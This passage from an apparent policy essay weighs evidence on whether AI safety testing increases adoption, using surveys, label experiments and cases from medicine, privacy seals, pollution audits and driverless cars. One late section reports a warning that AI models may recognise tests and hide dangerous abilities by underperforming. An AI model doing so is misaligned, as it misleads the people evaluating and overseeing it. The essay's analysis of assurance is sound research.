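Small firms also want proof that AI works. *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs*, based on a survey of 1,320 businesses, lists the barriers as cost, skills and this need for proof. Independent testing could provide it, but only if the testers measure how useful a product is. For example, a certificate showing that a chatbot resists hackers would not help a shopkeeper judge whether it will save time.

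### Trust and use across countries

Surveys of the public seem more favourable to the argument from trust. In *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) compared 47 countries in a study with the accounting firm KPMG. They surveyed more than 48,000 people between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI systems and 80% used AI regularly, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for age and education.

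Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI adds more to what people in emerging economies already have. A chatbot that explains a diagnosis is more useful to someone who lives a day's travel from a doctor. Such benefits could encourage both trust and use. People in emerging economies also reported more training in AI and were more likely to consider existing safeguards adequate. This last finding fits the argument from trust, but it concerns people's beliefs about safeguards and doesn't show that the AI they use has been tested more.

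Across all 47 countries, 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it. They may check its answers, or use it only where mistakes do not matter much. More trust might change what they use AI for rather than whether they use it.

Other surveys cast doubt on the high level of use in poorer countries. Tech Brew's *UN report finds gaps in global AI use and attitudes* (2025) describes a United Nations Development Programme survey of 21 countries. In countries with low or medium human development, 14.4% of people said they had used AI for health, education or work in the previous month, compared with about 23.6% in countries with high development. Yet people in the most developed countries appeared to trust AI less. The National's *What the India AI summit taught us* (2026) likewise puts adoption at 14.1%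 across the Global South and 24.7% in wealthier countries, and reports that the gap is widening.

These results are compatible with those of Gillespie and colleagues. The UN survey defined use more narrowly, and Gillespie's emerging economies include rich Gulf states such as the United Arab Emirates. People without an internet connection can hardly use a chatbot, and if a survey misses them, controlling for age and education cannot correct for their absence. The safest interpretation is that connected people in many emerging economies are keen users of AI, while a large part of the population has no access to it.

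The 2026 surveys give clearer evidence of optimism about AI than of its use. Gallup found more positive than negative feeling about AI in 34 of 37 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). But *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) distinguishes optimism from both trust and use, which varied widely across those countries. Young people in ten African and South Asian countries were generally more hopeful than their Western peers about what AI could do for their work and social lives, according to allAfrica's *What Will AI Do for Us?* (2026).

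The pattern has exceptions. The Pew Research Center found that about half of adults in Brazil were more concerned than excited about AI, as in the United States and Italy, compared with only 16% in South Korea. India ranks first for engagement with AI in Research World's *Trusting the Machine, Fearing the Consequences* (2026), a survey of 40,000 consumers. It also had the sharpest rise in nervousness of any country in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. In Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026), people with higher incomes were the most positive about AI and the most engaged with it, even though people in rich countries are less positive and less engaged than people in poor ones.

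Even a consistent correlation between trust and use would not show that trust causes use. People who use a chatbot every day may come to trust it because it usually helps them. Training in AI may also make people more likely both to trust it and to use it, which would produce a correlation even if trust had no effect on use.

| | Trust AI | Use AI | Trust and use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people with training | 80 | 80 | 64 |
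| 100 people without training | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| All 200 people | 110 | 110 | 73 |

In this example, trust has no effect on use, yet 73 of the 110 people who trust AI use it (66%), compared with 37 of the 90 who do not (41%), a difference of 25 percentage points. A label that made untrained people more trusting would leave their use unchanged. Training is a plausible common cause of trust and use, because Gillespie and colleagues found that AI literacy was associated with both.

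Changes over time also count against a simple link between trust and use. An announcement of the KPMG study carried by Mmegi, a newspaper in Botswana, compares the results with an earlier survey of 17 countries, done before ChatGPT's release in 2022. People had become less trusting and more worried as adoption rose. AI evidently spread quickly without rising trust, probably because it became much more useful and easier to get. Trust may still have helped, since use might have grown faster if people had worried less.

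### Experiments with labels and certificates

Experiments can avoid this problem, because researchers randomly choose who sees a label. Erlei and colleagues tested accuracy labels, which helped people choose better AI systems but did not make them use AI more. Results for labels meant to inspire trust are mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which such labels increased trust in AI and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues (2024), that found no evidence of an increase.

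Wischnewski and colleagues suggested that a label makes a difference only within a certain range of trustworthiness. It adds little if a system already seems good enough, and it may not help if the system seems hopeless. Similarly, in the clinic example, a test raises adoption only when buyers' initial confidence is low but not too low. This could explain why studies disagree, but researchers would need to measure how trustworthy people consider a system before they see the label, because otherwise the explanation would fit almost any result.

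Familiarity with a label may also matter. Fischer and colleagues note that one team of researchers studying online shopping first found that labels did not increase trust, then years later found them highly effective. Buyers may need time to learn what a label means. If so, an experiment that introduces an unfamiliar AI label for ten minutes could underestimate the effect of a well-known one.

People also care about who issues a label. Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of whom had practical experience with AI, and showed them labels for two image-recognition models. The labels resembled the European Union's energy labels for appliances and covered accuracy and energy use. One participant called them "Very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". The issuer's credibility was one of the strongest influences on trust, but participants disagreed about whether developers could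 certify their own models or a third party should. Five of the 16 had worked with at least one of the researchers, and nobody had to buy anything, so the interviews are better evidence about what people look for in a label than about its effect on sales.

*The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) reports an experiment in which 478 people were randomly given guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". They then answered questions about AI that helps with planning a route, parking and steering. The word "trustworthy" made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent than "reliable" did, but it did not change people's intention to use it, their general trust or their confidence in driving with it. Every participant saw one of the two words, so the experiment cannot show whether either is better than no label. It also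 did not involve testing the AI, so it shows that an unverified label can make a product seem more benevolent.

An experiment on robo-advisors, software that invests money for customers, comes closer to testing whether people would use AI. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and being able to hand any part of it to an advisor. One group had an AI advisor with no assurance. Another had an AI certified by TÜV, an organisation that many Germans know from car inspections. A third had an AI with formal verification, a mathematical proof that it would respect the customer's risk preferences. The fourth had a trained human advisor who had been externally audited.

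| Advisor | Average trust, from 1 to 5 | Average investment | Median investment | Share who invested nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 | 5.4% |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 | 6.2% |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 | 7.5% |
| Human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 | 3.1% |

Neither certification nor verification had a significant effect on trust. The median investment was €15,000 higher with the verified AI than with the unassured one, but the statistical tests give little support for the suggestion in the paper's title that verification might be "decisive" for investment. Differences as large as those in the table could easily arise by chance (p = 0.538 for the averages). The average investment was about €4,300 higher with the verified AI than with the unassured one, but individual investments varied so much that the 95%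 confidence interval runs from roughly €3,300 lower to €11,900 higher. The experiment therefore did not show an effect on investment, but it did not rule out a useful one either.

Almost everyone was willing to use the unassured AI for at least some of the money, so assurance could add few users. The share who invested nothing was slightly higher with certification and verification, but only by a few people. Tausch and colleagues also told participants plainly what each form of assurance did not cover. The group with the certified AI read that certification did not ensure the software worked correctly. Honest labels will often need such statements, which may make them less persuasive.

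The experiment also shows why a correlation between trust and investment doesn't mean that assurance increases investment. People who trusted their advisor more invested more, and trust accounted for 24% of the variation in investment, but certification and verification did not raise trust. Participants later learned that five years had passed and their investment had either grown by 10% a year or lost 3% a year. This news affected their trust far more than the type of assurance had. Outside the experiment, customers might also learn more from their first few months of using a product than from the certificate on its website.

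Safety information can also discourage use. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 participants discuss a real conflict in their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI. A third group saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth saw the same warning with an added statement that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

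The plain statement that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Both warnings slightly reduced trust and the stated likelihood of using the chatbot again. The shorter warning reduced that likelihood by 0.15 standard deviations and the longer one by 0.11. Even the larger effect is small. If you picked one person at random from the group shown the shorter warning and one from the unlabelled group, the warned person would report being less likely to return about 54% of the time.

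The warnings did not measurably reduce the chatbot's influence. People who saw them were about as convinced that they were in the right as people who saw no label, and no more willing to repair the relationship. The labels made the product slightly less appealing without measurably protecting users. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend improving the model's behaviour. In the dispute about adoption, this is a reason to judge safety work by changes in the product as well as by its label.

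All these experiments share a weakness as evidence about adoption. Participants answered questions about imaginary cars, imaginary money or a free chatbot that the researchers provided. None had to defend a budget, protect a patient or get a colleague's approval. A hospital's purchasing committee might reject every product without a certificate, even if the certificate would not change how any of its members felt about AI.

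### What makes AI usable in the Global South

*Closing the Adoption Gap*, a 2026 study by Kapur and Rosenberg published by the American think tank New America, draws on interviews, surveys and case studies from the Global South. It found that adoption depends less on what a model can do than on how well it fits the institutions, routines and infrastructure around it. They argue that this fit matters more than performance on benchmarks, and that technical work alone cannot close the adoption gap. Gaps in adoption also tend to compound for people who are already excluded, particularly women.

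According to Policy Magazine's *AI and the Global Majority*, teachers in Sierra Leone immediately took up an AI tool that answered questions over WhatsApp. An answer from the tool used less than one kilobyte of mobile data, compared with about 2.5 megabytes for a normal web search, so the teachers could afford to use it every day. If the tool had used as much data as a web search, a safety certificate would not have made it any cheaper to use.

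The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* similarly argues that weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions hold back adoption at the country level. It recommends affordable AI for specific tasks, adapted to local languages and needs. If these are the main obstacles, assurance alone will do little to increase adoption in many places, however much people value it.

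Testing is still relevant given Kapur and Rosenberg's findings, but they change what a useful test would measure. A ministry choosing a tool for village schools needs to know whether it works on cheap phones, in the local language and with the lessons that teachers already give. A test under those conditions could reveal dangerous errors as well as poor fit, and good results might persuade the ministry to buy the tool. Interviews and case studies cannot show how many more schools would adopt a tool because of such a test, since the organisations studied did not receive assurance at random.

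### What an experiment on real purchases would need to show

A convincing experiment would offer the same real products at the same prices to buyers, such as clinics or small firms, who spend their own money. Researchers would randomly choose some buyers to also receive the results of an independent safety test, including those for products that failed, and another group to receive an equally detailed report on features and ease of use. Without that comparison, researchers could not tell whether the safety information had persuaded buyers or whether any professional-looking report would have.

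The main outcome measured would have to be the total number of buyers who use AI, because sales of products that pass testing can rise even when adoption does not. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 firms would buy an AI tool without any test results. With the results, 60 of those 200 switch from a product that failed to one that passed, and the other 800 firms still buy nothing. Sales of the products that passed rise by 60, and their makers can report that certification increased demand, but the number of firms using AI is still 200.

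Researchers would then have to follow the buyers long enough to see whether they kept using the product. A certificate might increase purchases of software that staff abandon within a month. Or it might have no effect on purchases but prevent some failures that would have made people give up on AI. Researchers would also need to record errors and harm, including harm to people other than the buyer.

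Such an experiment would need many more participants than most of the label studies had. If 20% of firms buy AI without test results, the experiment would need about 1,100 firms in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%, and about 6,500 to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 22%. The robo-advisor experiment had about 130 people in each group.

Randomly informing some buyers would not show how developers respond when all of them have to pay for testing. To measure this, a government could introduce a testing requirement in some regions or sectors before others, ideally in a random order, and compare total adoption. Health care would be a good place to start because more businesses there have doubts that assurance could resolve. In the 2026 Canadian survey, 26.4% of businesses in health care and social assistance named cybersecurity or privacy as a barrier,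 about twice the average for all firms.

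## What do medicines, cars and other tested products show?

No one has yet run such an experiment with AI, but governments have required tests of other products for decades, and people who argue that safety helps adoption often cite that history. Guterres told delegates in Geneva that the technologies people trust most, such as aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, "earned that trust because we acted to hold their makers to account".

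### Aviation, nuclear power and M-PESA

The history of aviation is consistent with this claim but doesn't prove it. Flying became safer, cheaper and more popular over the same decades, under rules that applied to almost every airline. Without a group of unregulated airlines for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the growth in passengers came from the rules and how much from lower fares.

Nuclear power does not fit well with the idea that strict oversight leads to wide adoption. The industry has some of the strictest oversight of any, yet it supplies only about a tenth of the world's electricity, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Oversight may have been necessary for the public to accept any reactors, but it did not make them popular. Wiaterek and colleagues praise the International Atomic Energy Agency for building safety standards into its wider programmes for developing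 countries, but they give no evidence that more countries adopted nuclear power as a result.

The history of M-PESA, their other example, gives them little more support. Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator, launched the service in 2007. People who had moved to the cities used it to send money home by phone, and their relatives collected the cash from a nearby agent. Many had previously sent cash with bus drivers or friends, so M-PESA was faster and more convenient as well as safer. The government ordered an audit at the end of 2008, when millions of Kenyans were already using the service, so the audit cannot explain the early growth. The central bank had also reviewed M-PESA before its launch, which may have helped.

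Security probably mattered to M-PESA's customers, because a money-transfer service that loses their money is useless to them. But security was part of the service they were buying, so its importance to them is weaker evidence that an official test or certificate persuades people to use a product, which is what advocates of AI assurance need to show.

### Heart stents in Europe and America

It is better to compare one product under two sets of rules. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open narrowed arteries in the heart. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required makers to show that a stent was safe and effective, which usually took large randomised trials. In the European Union, makers had to show safety and performance to a private certifier they chose, and could usually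 do so with a smaller, cheaper trial. The study used monthly price and purchase records from 788 hospitals between 2004 and 2013.

European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, compared with 11 in America. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe about 10 months earlier. But European doctors knew less about the stents they were buying. Makers had published a trial before launch for 86% of the stents entering the American market, compared with 20% in Europe. Among stents with published trials, the median total number of patients studied per stent was 1,313 in America and 280 in Europe.

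Some makers were already selling a stent in Europe while they ran the larger trials for America, so Grennan and Town could see how European doctors responded to the extra evidence. Doctors used these stents more, and more steadily, as the trials went on. Stents without an American trial showed neither pattern. The stents in American trials seemed better from the start, but doctors were at first about equally uncertain about both groups, so the later difference probably came from the trials.

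Grennan and Town then modeled the market to estimate how stent use would change with different amounts of testing. The table shows the share of patients who would receive a stent after having their arteries examined. The last column shows the average amount, in dollars, by which the chosen stent would fall short of expectations.

| Testing before sale | Patients who receive a stent | Average shortfall |
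|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | $1,096 |
| European requirements | 24.0% | $560 |
| European requirements plus 6 months of American trials | 26.4% | $429 |
| European requirements plus 18 months | 29.0% | $292 |
| European requirements plus 30 months | 30.3% | $221 |

In this model, testing nearly doubles adoption, because without it cautious doctors and patients choose another treatment. The figure for no testing is an extrapolation, since every stent in the data had passed at least the European checks. The later rows are closer to the observed data and show smaller gains. All rows also hold prices and the range of stents fixed, so they leave out products that testing delays or keeps off the market.

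When Grennan and Town included these costs, they found that the total benefit to patients and makers would be highest if Europe required about 16 or 17 more months of testing, which would bring it close to American practice. The total benefit would then rise by 4% to 6%. Such a requirement could keep many products out. With 12 extra months of trials, the number of new stents over ten years would be between 32 and 76, depending on how many makers the cost deterred. But the worse stents would tend to disappear first.

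Europe needed less testing of its own because its doctors learned from American trials for free. When this is taken into account, the best increase in European testing falls to between 6 and 13 months, and the lower estimate of the gain is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If the United States had cut its testing to the European level, Europe's total benefit would have fallen by 6.4%. This supports the argument that countries gain from sharing tests, at least for a product that works much the same way in all patients.

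The best amount of testing also depended heavily on the model's assumptions. If each month of a trial had taught doctors only a fifth as much, extra testing would have been worth almost nothing. If trials had cost five times as much, requiring more testing would have produced no total gain in the more cautious version of the model. If doctors had learned as much from everyday use as from trials, additional trials before sale would have been unnecessary, and total benefit could have been up to 18% higher. They learned practically nothing from everyday use, however, because nobody systematically collected data linking each stent to the patient's outcome.

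Both markets in the study had basic safety rules, so it cannot show what would happen without them. It also concerns specialists who follow trial results closely. A nurse choosing a chatbot for a rural clinic is unlikely to read the chatbot's evaluation and would need an honest summary of it.

### The 1962 drug law

An earlier study of medicines reached almost the opposite conclusion. Since 1938, American law had required companies to show that a new drug was safe. In 1962 Congress also required proof that it worked, gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people, and removed a 180-day limit on the agency's decisions. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the average number of drugs with a new chemical formula fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70.

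To check whether the number would have fallen anyway, Peltzman used earlier data to predict how many new drugs companies would introduce, given the number of prescriptions sold and spending on doctors' services. The model predicted about 41 a year after 1962, far more than appeared. A comparison with Britain gave a similar result. Companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs in the United States as in Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

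Peltzman concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding bad ones, and put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases. He reasoned that if false claims had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for each new drug should have dropped as doctors learned the truth, but it barely dropped.

One of Peltzman's own checks was less clear. In reviews by the American Medical Association, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 were of doubtful value, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70, about half the share. Peltzman did not count this as an established improvement, since a difference that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. But with so few drugs, his test could easily have missed a real improvement. He also calculated that the waste on ineffective drugs was so small that consumers would have lost from the law even if it had eliminated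 all of that waste.

The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973, which Seidman describes in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*. Officials pointed out that the decline had begun before 1962, but Peltzman's model already allowed for that. Their better argument was that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years, which would mean the law had mostly removed drugs that patients could do without. Peltzman answered that the agency's classification was subjective and that an unpublished version of its list did show a significant change.

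The chairman, Senator Gaylord Nelson, challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman declined, because he was an economist and his argument also concerned drugs that companies had never developed. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, later supplied examples from Britain. He concluded that British patients had benefited from getting effective drugs sooner, and that the harm from extra side effects had been small. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drugs bureau retracted the agency's earlier statements that Americans were missing nothing.

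Some of the delay came from the way the FDA applied the law. Seidman reports that the agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and that staff blamed one official who was suspicious of everything the companies said. The FDA then removed some bottlenecks, and Wardell testified that approvals had improved markedly. Peltzman wanted to repeal the amendments, while Wardell wanted to keep regulation but release more drugs early and monitor them afterwards.

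Peltzman's article also left safety aside, although a safety scandal had helped to pass the law. Thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA kept it off the American market under the old rules, but doctors still received more than 2.5 million tablets for loosely supervised experiments, and ten American babies were born with deformities as a result. In a separate and more speculative analysis, Peltzman suggested that people would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of such disasters in exchange for faster medical progress. An FDA witness objected that nobody could put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. But even without dollar values, a regulator has to weigh the risk of such injuries against the deaths of patients waiting for a drug.

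The two studies cover different products and decades, so they do not strictly contradict each other. They also differ on how well buyers learn on their own. The pre-1962 drugs that experts doubted lost about 13% of their market share each year, which suggests that doctors were discovering some of the failures. Doctors who used stents learned almost nothing about them without trials. Required testing should therefore help most where users cannot tell whether a product works. The nurse would soon notice that a chatbot could not understand the local language, but might never notice that it missed one stroke in twenty.

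### A seal that attracted worse websites

Testing helps only if passing is good evidence that a product can be trusted. TRUSTe, an American company, sold seals that websites could display to reassure visitors about privacy. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites that had the seal with about half a million other popular sites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically checked websites for spam, spyware and similar problems. By SiteAdvisor's standards, 5.4% of the sites with a seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without.

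The laboratory's test in the earlier example was useful because good diagnostic tools passed it far more often than bad ones. TRUSTe's seal, by contrast, was more common on untrustworthy sites. By Edelman's figures, about 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew this should have been slightly more suspicious of a site that displayed it.

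This could happen because websites chose whether to apply to TRUSTe, whereas the laboratory in the example tested every tool. A site with a bad reputation, or none, has more to gain from a seal than a famous one, so a certifier with lax checks will attract sites that don't deserve a seal. TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites told it about themselves. It charged them up to $7,999 a year and earned nothing from those it turned away. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a site to change anything.

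The quality of TRUSTe's members also seems to have declined. None of the 28 sites with a seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 sites on its full list in January 2006. Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, but the trend is consistent with reputable founding members building the seal's reputation and less reputable sites then paying to benefit from it.

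TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every successful site had to make changes first. This may be true without contradicting Edelman, because a certifier can improve each of its members a little and still have members that are worse than average. A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor looked for problems, such as excessive email, that TRUSTe's privacy rules did not forbid. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But visitors who saw a seal about trust probably did not know how little it covered. TRUSTe's later conduct does not help its case either. The FTC (2015), the American consumer protection agency, settled a complaint that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual checks between 2006 and 2013.

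The seals may still have been good for business. Hundreds of companies kept renewing them, and Edelman cites research finding that merchants with seals on price-comparison sites could charge more without losing customers. A certificate can evidently increase sales without providing useful information, so evidence that AI certificates increased adoption would not show that the certified products were safer.

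BBBOnLine, a stricter rival, did better. It evaluated applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Only 3 of its 287 members in Edelman's data were untrustworthy, though the sample was too small to show that its members were more trustworthy than the average site. The detailed checks also created a backlog, and BBBOnLine issued only 631 privacy certificates before it closed the programme to new applicants. Buyers cannot easily see how carefully a certifier works, so certifiers that approve applicants quickly may win more business.

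### Who chooses the auditor

An experiment in India suggests how to reduce this problem. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat had required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Competition pushed the price of many audits below the cost of measuring the pollution, which implies that some auditors did not measure it.

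In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change these incentives. In a two-year experiment, they randomly assigned 473 factories to either the usual system or a reformed one.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | Random assignment |
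| Payment | The factory paid a price it had negotiated | A central fund paid a fixed fee |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Another team repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate reports, from the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above. This misreporting was worst for particles released into the air. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of factories broke the limit for these particles, but ordinary audits reported violations at only 7%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at factories in the reformed system, so dishonesty depended more on how auditors got their work than on the individual auditor.

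Pollution also fell under the reformed system, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. These factories faced the greatest risk from honest reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself. A government that copied only the central fund might see much less improvement, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee can still save time by making up the numbers. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat required random assignment of auditors in 2015, and 3ie (2019) adds that the regulator adopted predetermined fees.

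European stent makers also chose their own certifiers, but Grennan and Town found no sign that unsafe stents had reached the market, so this conflict of interest does not always cause visible harm. One possible reason is that national authorities monitored and audited the stent certifiers, while TRUSTe faced little scrutiny for years. The Gujarat trial is strong evidence that better incentives can make assurance honest. The trial did not include the factories' customers, so it does not show whether honest assurance increases sales.

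### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the closest of these examples to AI assurance, since they are AI systems. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car also hit the pedestrian, then dragged the person about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise withdrew its driverless cars nationwide. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the service in December 2024, although it blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition.

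Its competitor Waymo continued, and has published comparisons in which its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo did the calculations itself, but crashes leave police reports and insurance claims, so outsiders can check its results more easily than a similar claim about a chatbot's medical advice.

New problems still arose despite this record. In 2025, federal regulators opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and the company later recalled its software to correct such behaviour. An excellent average can hide a weakness in rare situations, because they barely affect the average.

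Even 100 million miles of driving is too little to measure how often driverless cars kill people. In the United States, a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet that went that far without a death might be safer than human drivers or just lucky. Testing AI for rarer and larger disasters is even harder, because nobody can wait for enough of them to calculate a rate.

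The market for driverless cars survived Cruise's crash, and Waymo went on to open its service to the public in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's better record may have reassured passengers and officials, but two companies are too few to separate the effect of safety from the effects of money, technology and service. California stopped Cruise but let Waymo continue, which shows that a regulator can act against one company without stopping a whole industry. A health ministry could likewise suspend one faulty chatbot and let clinics keep using the others.

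### How AI testing compares

AI developers have more control over their own tests than Gujarat's factories had over their audits. Gujarat's old system at least required an outside auditor and set the format of the report. The United Nations panel found that companies building advanced AI largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results those companies choose to share.

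The panel cited medicine and aviation as examples of independent assessment, but aviation has had a similar failure. American regulators let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Even a powerful regulator in a mature industry can come to depend on the maker's judgement, particularly when the maker understands the product best. This is even more likely with AI, because few governments have staff who can evaluate the most capable models.

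A product may also behave differently in a test than in normal use. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. According to the United Nations panel, AI models may also recognise when someone is testing them, and could then hide a dangerous ability by performing worse than they can. Volkswagen's engineers had to program the cars to do this, but the panel warned that an AI model might hide an ability with or without a person's instructions.

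Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring emissions on real roads. The United Nations panel similarly recommended tracking how AI systems behave after release, with real users and tasks. It also described methods for detecting signs of dishonesty inside a model, but outsiders need deeper access than developers usually give to use them on a closed model.

The stent study helps to judge how much testing AI needs before release. Buyers are very uncertain about the quality of many AI products, which is a reason to test more. But if models recognise tests or have memorised the answers, each month of testing reveals less about their quality, which makes long trials less worthwhile in Grennan and Town's model. Delay also matters more when products go out of date quickly. Sixteen extra months of trials may be reasonable for a stent that doctors will use for years, but many AI models would be obsolete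 before the results arrived.

AI developers could learn much more after release than the stent makers did. The company that runs a chatbot can see how people use it, and could combine that with reports of errors from clinics. A short test before release and careful monitoring afterwards would then be a sensible way to handle many ordinary mistakes. But the United Nations panel found that developers currently have no common standard for analysing use while protecting privacy, and that they cannot monitor copies of open-weight models. Monitoring is also unsuited to catastrophic risks, because developers need to find out before release whether a model could help someone start an epidemic.

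Some developers let outsiders test their models. METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that evaluate AI, have both tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This is better than relying on the results a company chooses to send, because outsiders can try things the developer did not think of. But these assessors are in a weaker position than bank examiners, whom banks cannot choose, because AI developers decide which assessors to admit and on what terms. An assessor might worry that publishing an unwelcome report will jeopardise its next agreement. Similar pressure corrupted the audits in Gujarat. There is no evidence that it has affected these assessors, but the arrangement relies too much on their integrity.

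Gujarat's reforms suggest changes that governments could make wherever officials want a market in third-party assurance, as they do in Britain. A regulator could randomly assign assessors to developers from an approved list, pay them from a levy on the industry, and have a second team repeat a random sample of their tests. Random assignment needs a good supply of qualified assessors. Anthropic and OpenAI have both turned to METR and Apollo Research, which may be a sign that there are few. Repeating some of the tests would be easier to start with, if developers gave the second team the same access as the first.

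The regulator would also need the power to act on the results. In Gujarat, the dirtiest factories cut their pollution the most because an honest audit could lead to a fine or closure. If nobody could stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, the public would learn of the danger from an accurate report, but the developer might release the model anyway.

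## When does testing or regulation slow adoption?

Regulators' power to stop dangerous products can also delay good ones. Critics of safety rules point to fixed costs that small suppliers cannot afford, months of delay, unclear law, and companies that stay out of a market. Even a well-designed test takes money and time.

### Fixed costs and small suppliers

The fixed cost of a safety test falls hardest on small suppliers. Suppose the test costs 60,000 and each customer pays 50. A supplier with 10,000 customers spends 6 per customer on the test, or 12% of its revenue. A supplier with 100 customers would have to spend 600 per customer and cannot stay in business, even if its product is safer. Small suppliers often serve people whom larger ones neglect, such as speakers of a minor language, so their customers may have no alternative.

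The cost of testing per user also depends on how many products a firm has. A firm with 10,000 users spread over 20 custom models would pay 1.2 million if each model needed its own test. That is 120 per user, which is more than its customers pay.

A small supplier could still do a lot of harm if a government exempted it from testing. For example, a hiring tool with 100 corporate customers might screen a million applicants. The government could instead pay for the test, or let products built on the same underlying model share one test of that model, with each firm paying separately only to test its own changes. A shared test would suit the many firms that adapt a large developer's model. They would still need the second, smaller test because their changes can remove safeguards that the developer tested.

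### The price of delay

If a product would bring its users 10 million a month, a three-month test that delays its release costs them 30 million in lost benefits. If a serious failure would cost 1 billion, the delay is worthwhile, ignoring the test's fee, when the test cuts the chance of failure by more than three percentage points, because 3% of 1 billion is 30 million. Cutting the chance from 5% to 1% would justify the delay, but cutting it from 5% to 3% would not.

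A delay for testing can prevent more loss than it causes and still be too long. Suppose a failure would cost 1 billion and each month of testing costs 10 million. The first month cuts the chance of failure by 2.5 percentage points, the second by 0.8 and the third by 0.2. All three months together prevent an expected loss of 35 million at a cost of 30 million, for a net gain of 5 million. Stopping after the first month would prevent an expected loss of 25 million at a cost of 10 million, for a net gain of 15 million.

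Companies and the public can also disagree about whether a test is worthwhile. If the developer would pay only 100 million of the 1 billion loss, perhaps because it would go bankrupt first, and the delay costs it 30 million in sales, it will want the test only if it lowers the chance of failure by more than 30 percentage points. The developer may sincerely object that testing costs too much, even if the test is worthwhile for everyone else.

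The harm from a slow approval process depends largely on what people use while they wait. The United Nations panel cites a report that one in four chatbot conversations is about health or wellness. If the nurse in the rural clinic would use a general chatbot until a tested diagnostic tool arrives, a long approval process could lead to more patients getting wrong advice. But if the clinic already has a good tool, it loses little by waiting for a slightly better one.

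The probability of failure is the hardest part to estimate. For catastrophic failures, nobody knows it to within three percentage points, so the calculation mostly shows which assumptions people disagree about.

### Unclear rules

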